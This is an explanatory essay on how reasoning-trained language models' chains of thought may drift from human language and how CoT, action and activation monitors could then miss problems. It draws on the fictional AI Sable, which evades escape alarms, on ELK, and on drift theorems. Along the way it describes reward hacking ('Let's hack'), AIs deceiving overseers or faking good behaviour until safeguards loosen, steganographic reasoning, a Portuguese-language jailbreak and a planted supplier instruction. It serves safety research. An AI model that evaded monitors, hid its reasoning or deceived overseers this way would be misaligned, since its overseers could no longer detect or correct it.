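# How an AI's Reasoning Can Drift Away from Human Language, and Why Automated Monitors Then Miss Problems

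## Written reasoning, hidden computation and what monitors read

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, often write out their reasoning before they give an answer. This text is called the chain of thought (CoT). Developers check it for signs of misbehaviour, but there is far too much for people to read, so automated monitors, usually other language models, do most of the checking. This monitoring depends on the text staying close to ordinary human language. Training can push the text towards odd vocabulary, private shorthand or ideas with no familiar human counterpart, and monitors may then miss problems.

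### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with one forward pass, in which numbers representing the text so far go through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the layer below, and the top of the stack outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. The numbers inside the stack are the model's activations. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed for them.

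This limits how many steps can follow one another within a pass. A pass can do a great deal of work in parallel, but a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one soon runs out of layers. Writing gets around the limit because each token the model produces becomes input to the next pass. A model that has to follow a ball through sixty swaps of five cups can write down the ball's position after each swap and so handle one swap at a time. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compared the chain of thought to working memory and pointed out that any long enough sequence of dependent steps in a transformer has to pass through the chain of thought.

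*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit on a model's hidden serial computation. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is roughly the longest sequence of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The bound for a transformer grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the length of the text in tokens and D the number of activations per token, so longer texts barely raise it. If a model fed its activations back in for a thousand steps without writing anything readable in between, the bound would be about a thousand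 times higher. A trained model may use little of the depth these bounds allow.

The argument so far shows that the tokens must carry information, but they could in principle carry it in a code that people can't read. Korbak and colleagues concede this. They still expect people to be able to follow the text, because a model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing and so comes to use words much as people do. They call this a "natural language prior". The model therefore needs to write because of its architecture, but what it writes is readable because of its early training, and developers continue to train it after that stage.

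### Imitation and reward

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model examples that each contain a question, worked reasoning and an answer, and adjust the model to make those texts more probable. The model has to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer, so it would do badly if it wrote gibberish between the question and the answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating example text, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published training recipe that added RLVR as a new last stage after SFT and preference training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) includes unit tests for code, answer verifiers and theorem provers among the possible checkers. An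 older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores outputs with a model of people's preferences, so those preferences still have some influence on the text.

The formal description in Sullivan and Koller (2026), *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, makes the difference plain. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and y the correct answer, and let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training then pushes up the average of

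P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over every possible z.

A reasoning text z affects this sum only through how often the model writes it and how often it leads to y. Two models that are right equally often receive the same reward, even if one reasons in clear English and the other in a code of its own.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in almost exactly this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct result and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Neither part scored the content of the reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, was often hard to read, and sometimes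 mixed English and Chinese.

Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, names this penalty as one thing that might limit drift. The model's need to write final answers that others can use might also limit it, because keeping up a second, private language would be inefficient. How strongly the penalty limits drift depends on the settings. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI gave it a small weight (0.001) and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the reference copy changed along with the model.

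### What a monitor sees

A CoT monitor reads the model's written reasoning, together with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. Developers can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. The method works surprisingly well because models often write down what they are doing in their reasoning, for instance when they exploit a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack" from one such trace. An action monitor sees only what the model does, such as the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that CoT monitors can catch misbehaviour that action monitors miss.

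Even a CoT monitor may not get the original text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw reasoning from the processed summary that some providers release instead, and from the explanation shown to the user. A summary can leave out hesitation and self-correction that would be useful to a monitor, and it can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

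The remaining option is to read the activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept in them, such as harmful intent. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless records. The probe was trained on over a million labelled passages, which may explain part of the gap.

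Since a probe does not depend on the wording, researchers hope it would keep working if the reasoning became illegible. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations from the original run hold something that a later reading of the transcript cannot recover. They had up to four models answer questions without any written reasoning, and trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed the answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used the same model's activations as it reread a paraphrased or reformatted version. Monitors using the original run predicted better every time, but they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the same model did the rereading in every comparison,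 the result does not show how well an outside reader would do with a text that only that model understands.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model can follow its written reasoning. Faithfulness is how far that reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can determine from its input whether the model's behaviour has a given property, such as being harmful.

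Suppose a company has an AI agent choose the cheapest of three suppliers. The brochure from one of them, Brill, contains a planted instruction to choose Brill, and the agent obeys. If its reasoning reads "Compared all three quotes, Brill is cheapest", the text is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor that sees only this text lets it through. If it reads "Brill doc cmd > px, go Brill", most people wouldn't understand it, but it faithfully records why the agent chose Brill. Only a monitor that knows the shorthand could flag it. An action monitor that compared the order with the three quotes might catch the agent in either case, without reading its reasoning.

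Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Instead, they have a language model score the written reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. A flawless argument in Chinese in reply to an English question scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage. They use only hard questions that the model got right, because on an easy question the model may not need the text, which could then be a justification after the fact.

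A monitor can misjudge reasoning even when the text is readable and complete. Li and colleagues asked models to look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the smallest of the three models tested, the jury matched the human grade in 42% of 59 cases. Always giving the most common grade would have matched in 53%. In one case, the jury accepted the model's claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Here the monitor lacked the competence to judge the claim, and clearer wording would not obviously have helped.

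Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, using factual questions with a hint that an authority favoured a certain answer. A monitor correctly identified the cases where the hint had changed the answer, but so did a simple rule that used only the answer. Seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism inside the model failed, so the monitor's success provided little evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful. The samples in both studies are small, but they are enough to show that a good result on one property is weak evidence of a good result on another.

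### Ways for reasoning to become unreadable

Schulz's roadmap concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A safety case that relies on CoT monitoring fails if the model uses its written tokens to make progress on a problem, but the reasoning in them is not apparent to human readers or other models. Schulz calls this encoded reasoning and divides it into three forms.

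- **Linguistic drift.** The model comes to express itself in a new language or dialect. The characters are familiar and there may be recognisable words, but the meaning is opaque. A related classification, *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, puts compressed ungrammatical sentences, mixtures of human languages and jargon under this heading.
- **Steganography.** The text reads normally and carries a second message, for example in the choice between synonyms.
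- **Alien reasoning.** The words may be familiar, but the concepts and rules of thumb behind them are foreign to human thought. Schulz compares the reader to a layperson faced with a proof in very abstract mathematics, for whom no simple translation exists.

A monitor can notice linguistic drift because the text looks strange, but steganography leaves the text looking normal. Alien reasoning is somewhere between the two in how easy it is to notice. It is also the form closest to conceptual drift, a change in the concepts a model reasons with rather than the words that express them. Schulz expected alien reasoning only at very high levels of capability, once reasoning that people can follow has become a bottleneck.

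Latent reasoning leaves no text to decode. The model carries out the steps in its activations, either by passing them back to the first layer in place of a token, which people often call neuralese, or by recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before the next token. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) deliberately separate this problem from that of illegible text. Their version of the depth measure treats a token as readable if its meaning came from pretraining, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not change the count even when it makes the text illegible in practice. A model could therefore have a low depth and a chain of thought that nobody can follow, so they recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

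A model might also encode its reasoning deliberately to escape oversight, which Schulz lists as a separate cause, but the drift discussed here arises without any intent to hide. It may be enough that the reward doesn't depend on wording, or that the model is under pressure to keep its reasoning short or to solve problems that human concepts fit poorly. Even steganography might begin without intent to hide. Schulz notes that the penalty for straying from the reference model discourages odd-looking language but may still allow meanings to shift inside sentences that look conventional.

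### A fragile opportunity

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025, with some forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They called readable reasoning an opportunity because AI might easily have developed without it. Korbak recalled in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that a decade earlier researchers expected agents to be black boxes that reasoned in high-dimensional vectors. They called the opportunity fragile because it may depend on how developers happen to train models now. The paper lists four ways it could be lost. First, scaling up reinforcement learning on outcomes could let the text drift from legible English, as human-written and human-judged data make up less of the training. Second, developers could train the reasoning text directly, for example to make it shorter or less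 offensive, and so make it a less reliable guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Third, training could affect the reasoning indirectly, for instance when it improves how final answers look, because the same weights produce both. Fourth, models with new architectures could reason in activations without needing to write anything. The paper recommends chain-of-thought monitoring as an addition to other safety methods, and warns that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning at all. In the talk, Korbak thought the move to new architectures was probably the most worrying of the four. Korbak also said that models were already using words in idiosyncratic ways, and that it was unclear how much this drift hampered monitoring.

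## The argument from scientific and folk vocabulary

The best-known argument that monitors will fail as an AI's thinking changes is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone. Part of the book tells the story of a fictional company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Sable and loses control of it. Galvanic's engineers choose to make Sable reason without words. The concepts it reasons with later change without anyone choosing it, and this later change defeats the alarm.

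### Vectors by design, new concepts by accumulation

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, talks in English but does most of its reasoning in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers. This is called latent reasoning, or neuralese. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on page 118 that discoveries in late 2024 had begun to show that models could do more this way than when they had to reason in words. A company that ignored such a result would fall behind its competitors. The companies in the story aren't worried, because they have other AIs that translate a little of the reasoning back into words, though imperfectly.

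Sable's concepts change overnight, while Galvanic leaves it working on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors that each produce a hundred vectors per second. That comes to over a trillion vectors. If each vector equalled one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words. By page 123, Sable has had so many thoughts about how to think that the content of its language has changed, "like how the language of science differs from the language of folk theory". Galvanic had trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen "clever tricks" that it had checked on earlier models, but the one that should now raise an alarm fails to do so.

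Either change could happen without the other. A translation tool might work on vectors if each stood for something people have a word for, but it would have no word to output for an idea people haven't named. A model could also write every step in English while gradually using the words in new senses.

Readers disagreed about how closely the two changes are connected. They were debating with Clara Collier, who had reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a rebuttal by Max Harms. One reader thought neuralese was central, arguing that a model's concepts will almost inevitably drift away from human ones when it reasons in vectors at that scale, and that making it reason in understandable language instead would probably make it much less capable. Another reader thought much the same could happen to a model that thinks only in English. For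 example, if an earnest model with a humourless overseer learns to be sarcastic, its words are as readable as before, but the overseer may not notice that their meaning has changed.

A video version of the story leaves out both changes. Its Sable reasons in ordinary tokens and never arrives at a new way of thinking. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the video's departures from the book. The video's creators wanted a simpler plot and an AI closer to current models, and they thought that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

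### The argument as premises

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument by telling a story. Set out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers rely on alarms and trained-in restrictions that they have checked on earlier models.
2. These safeguards respond to the concepts in which earlier models thought about dangerous things.
3. An AI that thinks for long enough, partly about how to think better, will replace many of those concepts with ones that work better.
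4. It can then think about the same dangerous things, such as escaping, without using the old concepts.
5. So the safeguards will stay silent when it thinks about escaping.
6. The developers will not notice in time, or they will notice and stop, and a less careful company will carry on.

The argument does not depend on AIs reasoning in vectors, so doubting that companies will adopt neuralese is not enough to answer it. Reasoning in vectors does make some of the premises easier to believe, because a vector need not correspond to a human word and people can't simply read vectors to check.

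Much of the argument depends on the claim that safeguards respond to concepts rather than to the danger itself. Yudkowsky and Soares support this claim with an example about lightning.

### The alarm for angry gods

They imagine an alarm trained to go off at thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts in a thunderstorm. They write that it might work for thoughts in English and in Spanish, but fail when the speaker starts to think about electricity and air pressure.

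Suppose a village with a tall bell tower builds the alarm, and a typical training example is "The thunder god is angry and will strike the tower." A Spanish speaker who has this thought uses different words, but each idea has a Spanish word and the ideas fit together in the same way. An alarm that has learned the ideas rather than the English words will still go off. Now suppose a physicist thinks, "Charge is building in that cloud, and the tower is its easiest path to the ground." The physicist expects the same thing to happen to the same tower, but the thought contains no god, anger or intent to strike, so the alarm has nothing to match. Better translation wouldn't help, because "charge" isn't the physicist's word for a god's anger.

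The alarm has failed only if the villagers wanted to know about lightning and used talk of gods as a sign of it because everyone they knew talked that way. If they wanted to know who believes in the thunder god, its silence is correct. The argument about AI likewise holds only if developers care about one thing, such as an escape, and training has tied the safeguard to one way of thinking about it.

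The physicist can also make plans that the villagers can't. Thinking in terms of charge may lead someone to invent the lightning rod, which villagers who blame lightning on a god's anger would have no reason to try. New concepts can therefore lead to actions for which the old alarm had no examples. This advantage also makes it plausible that training would push an AI towards new concepts, if they help it solve more problems.

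*But some AIs partly think in English*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a version closer to how an AI might plan. The AI describes its situation with a set of parameters, scores the possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. That action might involve lying to its operators, even though the AI never thought the word "lie". Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AIs might invent an abbreviated language, and ask how scientists in the year 1100 would have managed with notes written by Einstein. An abbreviated language could still express familiar ideas, but Einstein's notes are closer to the lightning example, because a medieval scholar could have read every word in Latin and still not understood them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is helpful for today's models to do much of their reasoning in English, because people can see warning signs, but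 they add that seeing a problem is very different from being able to fix it.

### What the Portuguese precedent supports

The book also gives a real precedent from the chatbots that companies released to the public in late 2022. The companies trained them in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still finding that the chatbots were more likely to comply if asked in Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it's easier to stop an AI from expressing a skill than to remove the skill itself.

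The chatbots' training failed when only the words changed. A request for the recipe in Portuguese concerns the same drug and the same chemistry, and every term in it has an English equivalent. This is easier to handle than the change of concepts in the lightning example, where the alarm is supposed to cope with different words and fail only when the concepts change.

The precedent partly supports the argument, because it shows that training can tie a safeguard to something much narrower than its developers intended. A safeguard that doesn't carry over from English to Portuguese also seems unlikely to carry over from talk of gods to talk of electric charge. But the companies could close the gap by adding Portuguese examples, which plenty of people could write. That fix wouldn't work for a vocabulary that no person has learned, because nobody could write the examples. The fault was also easy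 to find, because users could read the recipe the model produced.

The precedent also differs from Sable's case in other ways. A model's own habit of refusing failed, rather than a separate monitor reading its reasoning. The users switched the language to Portuguese, rather than the model drifting into it because it was better for chemistry. So the precedent offers no evidence that AIs will replace human concepts with better ones. Researchers can directly measure how well monitors work when a model's reasoning changes language, and have begun to do so.

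### Learning a vocabulary without translating it

Scientific vocabulary is a slightly odd model for something no monitor could follow, since schools teach it to children and teachers explain much of it in everyday words. But the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to expect such explanations to leave gaps.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that some successive theories are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the word "planet" as an example. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. Kuhn later explained the difficulty with his no-overlap principle, under which two terms for kinds of thing in the same theory can't apply to the same object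 unless one kind includes the other, as animals include dogs. The two meanings of "planet" violate this principle because both cover Mars but neither covers everything the other does. A follower of Ptolemy therefore couldn't add the Copernican term to the old vocabulary without giving up the old term.

A monitor that flagged thoughts about planets would have kept flagging them after Copernicus, but "planets" would have referred to a different set of objects. This failure may be harder to notice than the one in the physicist example, because the old word is still in use.

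Kuhn thought that outsiders could learn to understand an incommensurable theory. In his later account, translation fails locally, for groups of terms that people have to learn together, but a reader can still learn the other vocabulary as a second language. Kuhn had done this himself as a graduate student in the 1940s, when passages of Aristotle's physics looked like nonsense to him until he realised that the word translated as "motion" also covered changes such as growth. He first described this process as a special kind of translation, but later insisted that it was language learning and that the reader has to become bilingual.

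The standard reply to Kuhn is that two theories can be compared without exact translation. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* (Sankey, 1991) explains that terms from two theories can refer to the same things even if they differ in meaning, so statements in the two theories can agree or conflict. The villager and the physicist, for example, are both talking about the tower. A monitor that could identify this shared subject could be useful even if it couldn't interpret the word "charge". Sankey also points out that rival theorists usually share a natural language, which they can use to teach each other some of their new terms, although other terms may make sense only to someone who learns them within the theory.

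### What else has to go wrong

Since people can learn new concepts, a change in a model's concepts defeats a monitor only if the monitor stays the same. Galvanic checked its tricks on earlier models, but a company could retrain its monitors on the newest model's reasoning or use a copy of that model as the monitor. The copy would have the same concepts, but the company would need a reason to trust it.

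For monitors to miss a problem, other evidence has to be missing as well. To escape, an AI must copy files or open a connection, and an action monitor can look for these actions without knowing how the AI reasoned about them. Action monitoring helps less if people can't judge the effects of what the AI does, or if the AI acts too fast for anyone to step in.

For the monitor to miss a problem, it must also treat reasoning it can't follow as harmless. Kuhn knew he was misreading Aristotle because the passages made no sense. A monitor that flagged whatever it couldn't interpret would presumably have flagged Sable's reasoning, although the flags would soon be useless if most of an AI's reasoning were uninterpretable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that with more thorough monitoring tools, Galvanic might have noticed the change and aborted the run, and then another company with fewer safeguards would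 have gone ahead. That may well be true, but it is a point about competition, and it applies to any safeguard that takes time or money.

Retraining the monitor is also difficult because someone has to say which of the new thoughts are dangerous. The villagers could ask the physicist to go through some examples with them, but at Galvanic only Sable knows both vocabularies.

### When only the AI is bilingual

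The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked on this problem several years before the book came out. It described the core problem as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the diamond would still look safe in the video. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra component, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

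They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label. The trouble is that two very different reporters would get all of these cases right:

- **The direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are inside the vault.
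- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

Their answers differ only when the AI tampers in a way that no person would detect. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Until then, both have a perfect score, so training can't separate them. If the people labeling the examples make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

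The lightning alarm could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the villagers label thousands of thoughts as worrying or not. One alarm might learn to detect that a person expects lightning, and another that the thought would worry a villager. Both would pass every test until the physicist arrived. This can happen even when the concepts are easy to translate. Converting points in space into "inside the vault" takes a few lines of code, but training might still produce the human simulator.

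This outcome may become more likely as the AI's concepts get further from human ones. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, hoping to rule out the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But that model stays the same size however the predictor works, while the translator has to grow with every layer between the AI's concepts and ours. If the predictor represents a room as physical fields, a translator that counts the people in it may have to go from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and finally people. With enough layers, the human simulator is the simpler of the two, and the penalty favours it.

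They also considered having other AIs help people catch up with what the predictor has learned, though this might require far more resources than training the predictor did. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They had more hope for penalising computing time, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, so a direct translator might be able to look up the answer while a human simulator has to reason it out. But they could not show that this would always work.

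Christiano and colleagues deliberately study the worst case. They count a method as failed once they can describe a possible situation in which it fails, however unlikely, so their results don't show how often real monitors would fail. They write that large language models may mostly think in the same concepts as people, but that some of the models' thinking could be quite alien. Researchers now study whether people can translate the concepts inside real models.

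Their report is also relevant to the lightning analogy. They discuss a very similar case, in which people think in terms of solid objects and an AI thinks in terms of atoms, and they call it a useful picture but not a likely one. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's concepts aren't neatly at a higher or lower level than ours and may not look like concepts at all. Physicists can at least connect electric charge to the bolt that hits the tower. If Christiano and colleagues are right, the comparison with science makes the translator's job look easier than it would be.

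### Old concepts in abstract form

Two years before the book, Soares (2023) argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* that a safeguard can miss a dangerous thought even if the AI develops no new language. He supposes that developers have trained an AI to avoid thoughts about deceiving people. The AI also learns general methods, such as restating a hard problem in abstract terms and solving it in that form. Training that blocks plain thoughts about deception may not block the abstract version, and then the AI can reach a deceptive plan through steps that each look harmless. Developers can't easily train it not to restate problems, because it needs to do so for all kinds of legitimate work.

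The planning example in the book's supplement, with its parameters and scores, has the same structure. In both cases the AI could return to ordinary concepts afterwards, so neither depends on the claim that AIs will permanently replace human concepts. A safeguard might also work better here than with Sable, because the problem was first stated in familiar terms, and a monitor that saw the AI restate it abstractly could keep track of what the symbols stood for. Soares thinks a solution is possible in principle but would require understanding the AI's thinking much more deeply than people seem to expect.

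Soares was writing mainly about training an AI not to deceive, whereas ARC proposed training it to report what it knows. Soares says in a footnote that the post isn't a criticism of ARC's approach, but expects a similar difficulty there. An AI trained to give honest reports in simple cases might stop giving them as it became more capable.

### Does the story need a sudden jump?

Sable's language changes in a single night, so Galvanic has no time to retrain anything. In the thread under Harms's post, Collier objected that the whole case depends on jumps like this, with a radical break between the first AI of Sable's kind and the systems before it. Collier asked why the lessons from earlier models would be useless for containing Sable if its behaviour is only a stronger version of theirs. Collier agreed that the chance of catastrophe was unacceptably high. But Yudkowsky and Soares had set out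 to show that catastrophe is certain, and Collier thought they had not dealt with the possibility that gradual progress would give people time to adapt.

Part of the exchange concerned the difference between Sable's vectors and its concepts. Collier had written that Sable "develops neuralese" overnight, and a reader answered that the engineers had built the neuralese in from the start. Collier accepted the correction but thought it changed little, because Sable still comes up, unprompted, with a way of encoding its thoughts that its makers didn't anticipate and can't read.

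The same reader defended the book's conclusion by arguing that AIs have got around safeguards many times, as in the Portuguese case, so it is natural to expect them to do so again. Collier replied that many supervision methods have worked well, and that the book makes the stronger claim that "deep" capabilities are bound to defeat "shallow" tricks. Collier argued that calling a safeguard shallow does not show that it will fail, because that depends on the particular safeguard and AI. This seems right as a criticism of the premises listed above. They give good reasons to think that an alarm could stay silent, but the claim that it will do so rests mostly on the story.

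Another reader agreed that in the book the monitoring fails just as the AI becomes more capable, but thought the argument didn't need this. An update might scramble the AI's reasoning enough to break the monitor without changing the AI's abilities. Or the safeguards might block so many thoughts that the company relaxed them as a test, and an AI that knew about the test could behave well until the change became permanent.

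Neither case fully answers Collier. If an update breaks the monitor, a company that reran the monitor on known examples of misbehaviour after every update would have a fair chance of noticing. The case of the relaxed safeguards doesn't involve a change of vocabulary. Soares gives a better reply in *Deep Deceptiveness*, where he points out that an AI could gradually acquire a method of thinking while working on problems that don't involve deception, and only later use it to deceive. The AI's abilities would have grown as gradually as Collier expects, but the safeguard would still fail all at once. The developers would have had a warning only if they had already tested the safeguard on problems restated using that method.

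## What can be proved about drift when only answers are rewarded

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about changes in an AI's concepts, which nobody yet knows how to measure. Changes in wording are easier to study mathematically, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it might write. In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller used these probabilities to study how far training can move a model away from human language. They proved three theorems about RLVR and SFT, tested part of the theory on small models, and concluded that developers can't make the reasoning of the most advanced models easier to monitor without making those models perform worse. The proofs are short and fairly simple, but the conclusion depends heavily on how the paper defines drift.

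### Distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller treat human language as a probability distribution. For a prompt x, P(z, y | x) is the probability that a person would write the reasoning z followed by the answer y, and π(z, y | x) is the probability that the model would. Their measure of language drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the first to the second, averaged over the prompts people write:

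LD(π) = E_x [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ], summed over every possible z and y.

KL divergence measures extra surprise. Suppose a reader of human-written texts expects each text as often as the model would write it. The KL divergence is how much more surprised this reader is, on average, than one who knows how often people write each text. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something people write falls towards zero. The unit is the nat, and one nat means that the model typically gave the text about 2.7 times too little probability.

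Sullivan and Koller's measure rises sharply when a model stops using human phrases but only slightly when it invents something, because of the direction in which they take the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this direction penalises a model for leaving out things the target distribution contains, while the reverse direction counts only what the model does write. Suppose people would write a certain string of gibberish once in a billion times. A model that writes it half the time, and otherwise writes like a person, has drifted by only 0.7 nats by this measure. In the reverse direction, the divergence would be 9.7 nats.

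### Two traces with the same reward

Take a problem with only two possible reasoning traces, one in plain English and one in a private code. Both lead to the right answer equally often. People write the plain one 99% of the time. If a trained model writes it only 1% of the time, the drift is

0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats.

If the model writes the plain trace 0.01% of the time, the drift is about 9.1 nats. Each further hundredfold reduction in that rate adds about 4.6 nats, and the reward is the same in every case.

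Sullivan and Koller's first theorem proves that, in general, RLVR permits unlimited drift. They define an RLVR run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls. For each prompt, they pick the reasoning that people are least likely to write and imagine a model that always writes it and then gives the right answer. They blend this imaginary model with the starting model, gradually increasing the imaginary model's weight. The reward never falls, but the probability of all other reasoning shrinks towards zero, so the drift eventually exceeds any given limit.

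The second theorem bounds the amount of drift that SFT permits. Here a run is any sequence of models in which the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training examples on average, doesn't rise. A model that stopped producing the reasoning in the examples would have a higher loss. The proof splits the drift into the distance from human language to the training data, which is fixed, and a part that depends on how well the model predicts that data, which the starting loss limits.

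In the example with two traces, suppose the training data contain the plain trace 99% of the time, as human writing does. SFT can then never take the model further from human language than it was at the start. But if 99% of the examples are in code, a model that imitates them perfectly drifts by 4.5 nats, the same as the RLVR model. The bound is finite for each set of training data, but it can be enormous. It also assumes that every possible text has some probability of appearing in the data, which isn't true of a real, finite collection of examples. Sullivan and Koller's claim is about the maximum drift, and they say that a particular SFT run might drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

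### Would training move that way?

The first theorem shows that the reward doesn't prevent drift. It doesn't show that anything pushes a model towards the code, and Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it.

There is even some reason to expect a model to keep its starting mix of English and code. Suppose it starts by writing its traces in English 99% of the time and in code 1% of the time, and both kinds lead to the right answer in 30% of attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 2,970 successful ones will be in English and 30 in code. If training reinforces the successful attempts in these proportions, the model will keep writing in English 99% of the time.

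In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved a more general version for a simplified setting. In that setting, when the reward is either right or wrong, reinforcement learning converges to the fully successful model closest to the starting one. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning moved the model less than SFT did for the same improvement, even without an explicit penalty for moving, and the model kept more of its earlier abilities. Further tests on the science questions suggested that the model moved less because it learned from its own attempts. Methods that used outside examples moved it further, whether or not they also taught it what to avoid.

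Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT can take a model arbitrarily far doesn't contradict the second theorem. They measured distance from the starting model and allowed any training data, while Sullivan and Koller measure distance from human language and hold the data fixed. SFT on human solutions can move a model far from its starting point while bringing it closer to human writing.

An explicit penalty for leaving the starting model also preserves the balance between equally good traces. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the formula for the best model under a KL penalty of weight τ:

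π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(V(a) / τ) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model, V(a) is the expected reward of option a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the plain and coded traces have equal rewards, their ratio stays as it was. But suppose the code is right ten percentage points more often and the penalty has a weight of 0.01. The odds in favour of the code then rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the share of plain English falls from 99% to less than half a percent. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, proved that no fixed penalty of this kind can stop a model from settling on one strategy if the gap in reward is large enough relative to the penalty. Many developers don't use one anyway. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to learn better. Such limits are now returning, but they restrict how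 far a model moves from the version that generated its latest attempts, which is no protection against a slow change over many updates.

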